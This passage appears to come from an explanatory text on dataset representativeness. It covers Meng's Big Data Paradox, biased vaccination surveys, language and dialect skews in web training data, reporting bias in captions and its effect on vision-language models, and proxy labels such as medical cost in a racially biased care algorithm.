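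Let *G* be the quantity of interest for each person, such as 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would not. Let *R* be 1 if the person is in the dataset and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be the fraction of the population in the dataset. Write E for an average over the whole population, so that E(*R*) = *f*. The average of *G* among the people in the dataset is E(*RG*) / *f*. Its error is the difference between this and the true average:

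E(*RG*) / *f* − E(*G*) = [ E(*RG*) − E(*R*) E(*G*) ] / *f*

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which equals their correlation, *ρ*, times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), because *R* can only be 0 or 1. Writing *σ* for the standard deviation of *G* and simplifying gives Meng's identity:

error = *ρ* × √( (1 − *f*) / *f* ) × *σ*

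The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly being recorded is associated with the quantity measured. The middle term shrinks as the dataset covers more of the population. The last term, *σ*, is larger when people differ more in that quantity. The identity is exact regardless of how people came to be in the dataset, provided the recorded values are correct.

The identity also shows how large a random sample would be equally accurate. A simple random sample of *n* people has an average squared error of about *σ*² / *n*. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives

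*σ*² / *n* = *ρ*² × (1 − *f*) / *f* × *σ*²

and solving for *n* gives the effective sample size:

*n* = *f* / ( (1 − *f*) *ρ*² )

Suppose a dataset covers half of a country's 20 million adults, and the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity being measured is 0.05. Its effective sample size is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.0025) = 400, so its ten million records estimate the population average about as accurately as a random sample of 400 people.

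Suppose half of all adults own a car, and a dataset of ten million adults includes 52.5% of the owners and 47.5% of everyone else. The correlation between owning a car and being in the dataset is only 0.05, which is easy to overlook, but the dataset would overstate car ownership as 52.5%. An analyst who treated the records as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.03 points and be almost certain of the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

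Population size doesn't appear in the formula. If the country had 200 million adults and the dataset still covered half of them with the same correlation, its 100 million records would also be worth 400 random ones. Random sampling avoids this by keeping the correlation to around one divided by the square root of the population size. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large 2016 election survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be worth about 400 random ones.

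The formula gives even smaller numbers for the invented examples. For estimating district A's share of burglaries, the 120 burglaries in the police record are about as useful as nine picked at random. For estimating how many people with few savings repay, the bank's 50 loans are less useful than three picked at random. Each figure applies to only one question, because the correlation depends on what the analyst wants to measure. The same police record might be nearly perfect for finding out what time of day burglaries happen.

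### Three vaccination surveys

Analysts can rarely calculate the correlation, because that requires knowing the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

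| Survey | Responses | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4.2 points |

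The two large surveys overestimated vaccination. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size for this question was below 10. Its margins of error were too small to see on a graph and essentially never included the official figure, while the smallest survey's margins included it in 10 of 11 waves.

Education explains part of the error. People with at most a high school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated, are 39% of American adults but were only 21% of the Facebook survey's respondents, even after its operators had weighted the answers by age, sex and some other characteristics. But the Household Pulse was weighted to match the population's education and race, and was still wrong by 14 points. A sample can have the right share of high school graduates even if those in it aren't typical of high school graduates in general, so comparing a dataset's demographics with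 a census isn't enough to show that it is representative.

The operators of one of the surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agree that large surveys are no panacea but object that Meng's framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias, and that no single number can summarise whether a survey suits every purpose. They are right that the error may have other causes. If some unvaccinated people claimed to have had a dose, a correlation calculated from the total error would wrongly attribute those false answers to selection. But the estimates are just as inaccurate whatever the cause. The official count is unlikely to be at fault, since a 10% error in it would account for at most ten percentage points.

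The Facebook survey suggests that data can be representative enough for one purpose and not for another. Its operators had said that its main use was comparing places, times and groups. In March 2021 its ranking of the states by vaccination agreed only weakly with the official ranking (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, so the survey became much more useful for comparing states even as its national figure got worse.

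Surveys in other countries were also inaccurate. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 14 for a designed survey with about 2,700 responses. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official figures for adults under 60 and found significant errors in 29, including 24 overestimates. Careful design evidently reduces this kind of error but does not eliminate it.

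### Web text as a sample

Nobody can calculate an effective sample size for the text that trains language models, because nobody has defined the population that text should represent. The population might be everyone alive, everyone who will use the model, or everything ever written. Meng's argument still applies to any question about proportions, because ten trillion words gathered in the same way as one trillion will over-represent the same writers.

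The mix of languages on the web differs greatly from the mix that people speak. Bengali has about 285 million speakers, between 3% and 4% of humanity, but *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) cites estimates that it makes up less than 0.5% of web content, while English makes up about half. Developers can widen such differences when they choose what to train on. English made up almost 90% of the training data for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2.

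Size does help with coverage, as the largest audit of this kind shows. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in web addresses to try to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text. In an earlier version of their analysis, which sampled about one fiftieth of the English documents, almost nothing appeared to come from the Caribbean. That gap disappeared when they included all the English documents, and each of the 266 combinations of world region and cultural topic contained at least 50 documents.

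Fifty documents is a low threshold, however, and regions differed in size by a factor of more than 100. Individual locales, each a combination of a language and a country, differed far more. British English in the United Kingdom had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546. About 10% of the combinations of locale and topic had fewer than 50 documents.

Document counts can also exaggerate how much of a place the data cover. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 locales that had enough text to analyse. In 34% of them, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 locales, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. A model trained on documents mostly from one website may learn very little about the country.

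These findings cover only part of the collection. The method could assign a region to just 25.61% of the documents, so the other three quarters could change any estimate of a country's share. A region label also means only that the address suggests a link with a place, not that the author lives there. Even the labels the researchers were most confident in matched the region declared on the page only 41.4% of the time. The automatic topic labels are weaker still, agreeing with two human annotators on only 22.4% of the topics the annotators could settle. The audit's counts of documents and websites are more reliable.

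A group can have plenty of text in a dataset and still be outnumbered by a larger one. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched training data for 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word. American spellings predominated in all six web, book and encyclopedia collections, from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. Vocabulary was less lopsided, at 61% to 75% American. Across 21 datasets for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and preferences, 76% of the 28.9 million matching forms were American.

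The audit's statistical tests compare these shares with an even split, which is a questionable target. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, but schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and many other countries use largely British conventions. The audit can't show whether 76% is too high without figures on how much English people write in each style. It does show that American forms are the majority nearly everywhere a model might learn them. British English has enough examples and wide coverage, so its speakers can only complain about proportions, or about a model that treats the most common form as the normal one.

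### What filters remove

Filters discard most collected web pages, and they can make a collection less representative even when no rule mentions a group of people. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) applied the filtering rules from two English collections, MassiveWeb and C4, to the same Portuguese web pages. The MassiveWeb rules removed about 20% of the documents, and the C4 rules, with some left out, removed about 43%, though these totals don't show whose writing was removed.

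The filter for C4, a dataset of English web text, discarded every page containing a word from a list of slurs and sexual terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited the result in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), using software that estimates a document's dialect from its words. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. The dialect estimates are rough, but misclassification alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

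To build a quality filter, a developer trains a small model to recognise writing that resembles a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or published books, and keeps the pages that score well. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a filter of the kind used for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues cite this work in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) as an example of how developers' values become part of a model. Even if a developer has good reasons to prefer polished prose, the filtered collection will under-represent people who don't write it.

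### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes representativeness a legal duty for developers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act does not define "sufficiently representative" or set a numerical threshold for it, but it ties the standard to the system's intended purpose.

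The rest of the article uses all three meanings. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, which could require matching proportions, enough members of each group, or both. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, which means covering the situations in which the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. A lender whose records include only past borrowers has such a gap, because it will use the system on everyone who applies.

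Proving compliance may be harder than understanding the duty. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. The developer of a hiring system can find figures on the workforce's age and sex, but not on how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The word "sufficiently" allows for this, but leaves regulators and courts to decide how much is enough.

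Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 10 would apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Whether Article 10 already binds a particular developer in December 2026 therefore depends on the amended timetable and the type of system.

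## What people mention and what they leave out

Reporting bias is the difference between how often something happens and how often people mention it. For example, hardly anyone who writes about a friend mentions that the friend was breathing. Even a dataset with text by every person on Earth would describe the world badly, because people leave out most of what they know. Better sampling can reduce selection bias, but not reporting bias when all the writers leave out the same things.

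### Murder and breathing

In the early 2010s, many AI researchers tried to collect common knowledge by counting statements in text, assuming that a claim people write more often is more likely to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this assumption against undisputed facts. They used Google's counts of short word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, and Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "A person may have eyes".

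The web text contained "murdered" 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to about 1.9 million, still well below "murdered". People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time", and they mentioned somebody's head about 1,100 times as often as somebody's gallbladder. Knext counted more claims about breathing (41,215) than about murder (16,890), at least partly because it discards any claim about murder that doesn't mention a victim.

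Transport accidents allow a closer comparison because official statistics exist for them. The last column below is the number of mentions in the web text divided by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
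| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because the text also covers other years, other countries and fiction. But a program that learned only from the mentions would estimate that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles.

The arithmetic resembles that of the two districts with different reporting rates for burglary. Let *r*(*x*) be the average number of mentions per occurrence of *x*. For any two events *x* and *y*, the ratio of their shares in the text is

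*T*(*x*) / *T*(*y*) = [ *W*(*x*) / *W*(*y*) ] × [ *r*(*x*) / *r*(*y*) ]

Reporting bias can distort proportions far more in text than in police records. The police can record a burglary only once, so the reporting rate can't exceed 1, but people can write about one plane crash thousands of times.

### Why people write "a cat and a dog"

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow unspoken rules, or maxims. Speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say what they have grounds to believe (quality), stick to what is relevant (relation) and avoid ambiguity (manner).

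Suppose a photograph shows a cat to the left of a dog. The caption "a cat left of a dog" is accurate, but most people would write "a cat and a dog". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use the maxims to explain why:

1. Nobody has asked where the animals are, so their positions are more information than the reader needs.
2. A reader who assumes that the writer is being relevant will take the position to matter, and look for a reason that doesn't exist.
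3. "Left" is ambiguous, because it could mean the viewer's left or the dog's.

The longer caption becomes natural if it answers a question the reader has. Someone introducing a newly adopted cat to relatives might well write "the new cat is on the left". What people leave out therefore depends on what they think the reader wants to know, and most people who caption a picture know very little about who will read it.

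People leave out facts that seem unimportant as well as those that seem obvious. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a scratch on someone's left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but people rarely mention it. Reports of a forest fire list the houses destroyed but seldom the chipmunks killed. This bias is hard to reverse with a formula because rare things can be over-reported or ignored, depending on whether anyone cares about them.

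### Language models and the colour of bananas

Early language models inherited the bias and in some respects made it worse. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The person is". They compared the scores for each action with how often it happens in an American's life, using a measure of divergence that is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was 2.94 for raw counts of web phrases, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were further from the real frequencies than the raw counts were.

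The models captured some things that people rarely state, and their estimates for blinking and eating were better than the web counts. But they exaggerated rare events such as dying. BERT ranked "killed" as the most likely verb after "The person is". When GPT-2 continued a sentence about a man turning on a tap, it sometimes wrote that water began to flow, and once that his blood sprayed everywhere. This criticism is partly unfair, since the models learn to predict what people write next, and a sentence that begins "The person is" probably comes from a news story more often than from an account of someone blinking.

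Colours make a cleaner test because people agree on the colours of many objects. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is 4.3 times as frequent as "yellow banana". If one banana in ten were green, writers would have to mention a green banana's colour about 39 times as often as a yellow one's to produce this ratio. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had crowd workers rate how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours. The predictions of text-only models correlated more strongly with the word counts (about 0.63) than with the human ratings (about 0.41). Models trained on both pictures and text came closer to the ratings. The researchers concluded that training on text alone limits what a model can understand.

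Results from larger models soon weakened that conclusion. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots. Choosing the colour that books mention most often gave the right answer for 43.9% of the objects. After seeing five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model got 82.3% right and the largest of Google's PaLM models got 80.8%. The smallest GPT-3 got 19.7%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to human judgment. GPT-3's answers also moved closer to the counts from books at first, then slightly away from them in the largest version. PaLM's answers moved further from the counts with each increase in size.

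Scale overcame much of the bias for simple properties of objects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the counts cover only colour words directly before an object's name, so the large models may have memorised longer passages that do state the usual colour. Gordon and Van Durme noted that text also contains indirect evidence: "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A model that can combine many such hints could learn facts that people hardly ever state outright.

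### Four things that captions seldom contain

Kamath and colleagues argue that some omissions are harder to overcome. They studied vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, and used Grice's maxims to predict that captions would lack information about space, time, number and negation. People write "a group of cats" because counting six cats takes effort and few readers care. They don't write that a thrown ball will fall, because everyone knows it, and they don't mention that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots. The researchers left colour off this list because a model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to a horse, whereas scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

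To test the prediction, they searched the captions and other text in four collections for keywords:

- "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for space
- "before" and "after" for time
- the numbers from two to ten, as words or digits
- "not" and "n't" for negation

Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers checked 100 matches by hand for each kind of information in each collection and multiplied the total number of matches by the share that were relevant. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images with captions from the web, 8.8% of captions contained a number, but only an estimated 1.7% used it to count something visible in the image.

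| Estimated share of texts (%) | Space | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Training data of Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo have public training data. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text and got many spatial statements and counts wrong. These errors are one reason the hand-check halved the figure for number.

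The estimates are approximate. With 100 checked matches, the 1.7% for counting in LAION could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 2.4%. The short keyword lists also miss some cases, such as "a dog without a collar" or "a bicycle behind a tree". Neither problem is likely to change the main finding, since the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions, about 30 times the estimate for all four spatial phrases together.

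The researchers then tested models on each kind of information, using pictures that people find trivially easy:

- 412 pictures of two household objects, where the model chooses between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of"
- 507 pictures of between two and ten objects to count
- 800 pictures with four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of which is true
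- 200 pictures that show a moment either before or after some event

| Correct answers (%) | Space | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Largest CLIP model | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
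| OpenAI's o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On average, the open models scored 54 points below people. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, did worse than guessing on negation because they ignored the word "not". Given a picture of a red car, such a model scores "not red" higher than "not blue", because "red" matches the picture.

### More data, larger models and more languages

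If people everywhere leave out the same things, collecting more captions in the same way should not help. Kamath and colleagues tested this with 32 CLIP models that differed in size, number of captions available (80 million to 2 billion) and length of training. Errors on ordinary object recognition fell steeply with scale, but errors on space and time did not fall, and errors on negation stayed near 87%. Counting improved so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

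The evidence about larger models is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 were trained on the same data, with the same share of spatial text, yet the larger one scored 24 points higher on space. It did no better on negation and barely better on number and time.

Speakers of other languages notice different things in pictures, so their captions might fill the gaps. The researchers tested a small CLIP model trained on additional captions translated into English. It scored about 4 points higher on negation than the English-only model, but still below chance. It did worse on the other three tests, including counting, where it scored 23.3% compared with the English-only model's 43.4%. The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages leave out these kinds of information. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because they did not count the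 keywords in the translated captions. Also, a model that learns little from spatial captions in English might learn equally little from translated ones.

### Asking people to mention more

What people mention in a caption depends on the question they think they are answering, so different instructions can change what they mention. COCO's annotators were instructed not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, and their captions hardly mention time. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo included requests for the number and positions of objects, and their training data contain more of both than LAION's captions, which people wrote without instructions. However, LLaVA's data contain less counting than COCO's, and Molmo's contain less about space.

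These collections also contain different pictures, so Kamath and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They gave online workers the same 100 pictures with one of four sets of instructions. In the last set, they asked for all four kinds of information. PixMo is the caption collection made for Molmo.

| Captions out of 100 that mention | Space | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's instructions | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
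| LLaVA-1.5's instructions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo's instructions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Instructions asking for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Each row covers only 100 captions, so small differences such as 14 against 21 mean little, but the increases for negation and time are far too large to be chance. They show that people can easily describe negation and time but normally choose not to, which strongly supports reporting bias as the reason captions lack them.

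Asking for one kind of information did not reliably produce the others, and neither did asking for longer captions. When the researchers required at least 50 words, the shares that mentioned space and number roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions mentioned negation or time. A developer therefore has to know what is missing before asking for it. The method is also expensive for collections as large as LAION, and the researchers could not afford to pay people to write new training data on that scale.

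Negation raises a further difficulty because the list of things a picture does not contain is endless. An annotator who has to include a negation must pick one of them, and a model might learn which absences annotators like to mention instead of how "not" works.

### Does rarity cause the failures?

The argument so far is that people leave certain things out of captions, and that models fail at those things because they are rare in the training data. The experiment with instructions supports the first claim. The researchers' evidence for the second is mostly a correlation between how often a kind of information appears in the training data and how well models handle it.

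The researchers' figures include exceptions to that correlation. Negation is about ten times as common as time in Molmo's training data, but Molmo 7B-D gets only 22% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on negation, against 61% on time. This comparison is weak by itself, because tests of different skills may not be equally hard, but there are also exceptions within one skill. Spatial text makes up twice as large a share of LLaVA-1.5's data as of Molmo's, yet Molmo 7B-D scores 26 points higher on space than the better LLaVA model. Molmo also learned from coordinates marking where objects are in a picture, which a keyword search can't count.

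Only an estimated 0.1% of LAION's two billion captions contain spatial information, but that is still about two million captions, and a child learns "under" from far fewer examples. CLIP's training method helps explain why it doesn't learn such words. The model learns by picking out the right caption for each picture from a batch. If only one picture in the batch shows a cat and a dog, the model can match it to "a cat left of a dog" while ignoring "left of". Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix. Adding spatial captions might therefore help little unless some batches contained picture-caption pairs that differ only in how the animals are arranged.

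Changing the training data and observing the effect gives better evidence than a correlation. The researchers further trained the larger LLaVA-1.5 model on about 26,000 examples. Counting examples made up 6.9% of the data in one version and 39% in the other, matching the share that the researchers' instructions had produced.

| Further training | Counting score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8 |
| 26,000 examples, 6.9% with counting | 50.7 |
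| 26,000 examples, 39% with counting | 54.4 |

The two training sets were the same size, so the extra 3.7 points probably come from the counting examples. This is evidence that rarity is one cause of failure at counting. But the gain is only about 19 more pictures counted correctly out of 507, and a score near 50% on that many pictures has a margin of error of about 4 points. Testing both versions on the same pictures makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the effect could still be close to zero or twice as large. The added examples came from an existing set of counting questions, so the experiment measured the effect of practice at counting and didn't directly test captions written under better instructions. Even with the added examples, the model scored 46 points below people. There was no similar experiment for space, time or negation.

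Other work suggests that training can help with negation too. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that a new training method raised the scores of three CLIP-type models by 5 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions with negated captions, though the best of the three still reached only 41%.

### Space and number in late 2026

The models that Kamath and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers started from questions that at least one recent model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People working without tools got 90.8% right on the original questions, to which the researchers later added variants. The best models therefore no longer trail people on simple questions in general.

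The models' remaining mistakes are mostly about space and number. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Another model classified the errors, though a second model largely agreed with it. Because the researchers chose questions that models found hard, these percentages show where models are weak but not how often they fail in everyday use.

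Models could be making these errors because they haven't learned what spatial words mean, as one might expect if captions seldom use them. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested this by asking models about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and other shapes, for example whether a cube is narrow enough to pass between a cylinder and a sphere. Using little reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 76% to 86% of these questions correctly from a picture, where guessing would get half. Given the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation instead of a picture, they got 99% to 100% right.

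The models can evidently reason about these relations but have trouble working out the layout from a picture. This rules out the simplest version of the rarity argument, that models can't handle the relations at all. A weaker version could still be true, because captions that describe positions might be what teaches a model to read a layout.

Reasoning can sometimes make up for the weakness without any new data. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on a spatial test from 61% to 95%, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. Reasoning helps much less on some other tasks. Kelly and colleagues required models to answer four versions of each question correctly, four times per version. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55% to 98%, but its score on vision questions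 rose only from 67% to 70%.

Models count less accurately as the number of objects grows. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, found that nine models almost always counted up to four dots correctly. Their accuracy ranged from 59% to 92% on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and from 11% to 52% on photographs of 8 to 80. Reporting bias predicts this decline, since people count small groups and write "several" for larger ones. But larger groups are also harder to count for anyone who has to keep track of which objects they have already counted.

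Two findings favour that second explanation. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reports that most of Claude Opus 4.7's errors in counting shapes did not come from missing or misreading individual shapes. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) describes current models as trained on massive amounts of counting data. If so, counting is no longer rare in their training data, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model the paper compared, was still off by an average of 4.4 objects per picture. Developers don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check how common counting is.

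Puzzles that require repeated looking remain much harder. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85, the best result of six models, while three people averaged 96%. None of the models correctly counted the tangled loops in any of five pictures. Difficulty following a line from one end to the other seems a more likely cause than a shortage of captions, though few captions describe tangled loops.

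Much less is known about how the newest models handle negation and time in pictures. Only 12 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* concern things that did not happen or do not exist, and its category for dates and calendars was removed after quality checks. The best negation score in the tests by Kamath and colleagues was o1's 64.7%. Models have since improved on space and number, so the best negation score is probably higher today, but that improvement can't show whether the remaining errors come from rare captions or from something else.

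## Recorded labels that stand in for something else

Captions leave a great deal out, but a caption that mentions a cat usually does mean a cat. Labels in other datasets can stand in for something else. No hospital database has a column for how much care each patient needs, so a developer who wants to predict need has to use a proxy, such as what each patient cost. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) use the term "construct" for what a proxy stands in for, which here is the need for care.

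### From construct to proxy

Choosing a proxy means making assumptions, which people often leave unstated. Nobody can observe socioeconomic status directly, for example, so a researcher might use income. This assumes that income tracks status, but that assumption is wrong for a wealthy artist who earns little. It also assumes that the recorded income is correct. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone who received a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefits as a result.

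Machine learning researchers mostly test whether a model predicts labels it hasn't seen. Social scientists also test the labels. Reliability is whether a measure gives the same answer when someone repeats it, and validity is whether it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe one main kind of reliability and seven of validity:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | If nothing has changed, does measuring again give the same result? |
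| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover all of the construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant validity | Is it related to other constructs only as far as it should be? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict other things that ought to go with the construct? |
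| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | Are the effects of using it acceptable? |

Universal Credit's measure of income fails the first test, because the result depends on the day the claimant applied. COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, has a problem with content validity because it defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. COMPAS scores might still agree well with those of rival products, since the rivals may use arrests too, but agreement between two measures is reassuring only if they are likely to have different errors.

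Unlike the other tests on the list, consequential validity concerns the world someone would want, *V*, as well as the world as it is, because a perfectly accurate measure can have effects that people reject.

### Errors that differ between groups

Let *h* be a person's true value and *m* the recorded one, so that

*m* = *h* + error

When people measure height carefully with a ruler, their errors average roughly zero, so they cancel out over many measurements. But Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, and men did so more often and by more. Even the average of a million profiles would therefore exaggerate the height difference between men and women.

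Differential measurement error means that, among people with the same true value, the error is larger for one group than for another. Suppose a company uses recorded sick days as a proxy for illness. Hourly workers lose pay when they stay at home, so they work on four of the days they are ill. The figures below are invented averages per year.

| | Salaried: days ill | Salaried: days recorded | Hourly: days ill | Hourly: days recorded |
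|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups work through four days | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Only hourly workers do | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Only hourly workers do, and they are ill more often | 10 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

In the first row the record is wrong about both groups but right that they are equally ill. In the second it shows a difference that doesn't exist, and in the third it hides one that does. If *b* is a group's average error, then

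recorded difference = true difference + (*b* for salaried − *b* for hourly)

In the third row this is (10 − 14) + (0 − (−4)) = 0.

The number of workers does not appear in the formula, so adding records from a thousand more companies with the same pay rules would only reduce chance variation and make the analyst more confident in the same wrong answer. Even a complete record would not remove the error. Meng's identity gives zero selection error when a dataset covers everyone, but it assumes the recorded values are correct.

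### Medical cost and the need for care

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a leading product of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such products score about 200 million Americans a year. The software uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical cost in the next. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer says cost is attractive because it summarises many health needs, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

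The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the patients' costs, diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the proxy with a reference measure for the same people, mainly the number of active chronic conditions.

Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Yet the two groups had similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs were $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The software predicted cost, its label, about equally well for both groups, so a held-out test on cost would have revealed few problems.

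The label was the problem. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

As a result, only 17.7% of the patients who qualified automatically were Black. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill, and the share rose to 46.5%. This much-quoted figure is an upper estimate of what better software could do, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software had to predict. In a more realistic second experiment, the researchers trained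 three models in the same way on the same data, changing only the label, and looked at the top 3% of scores among patients set aside for testing.

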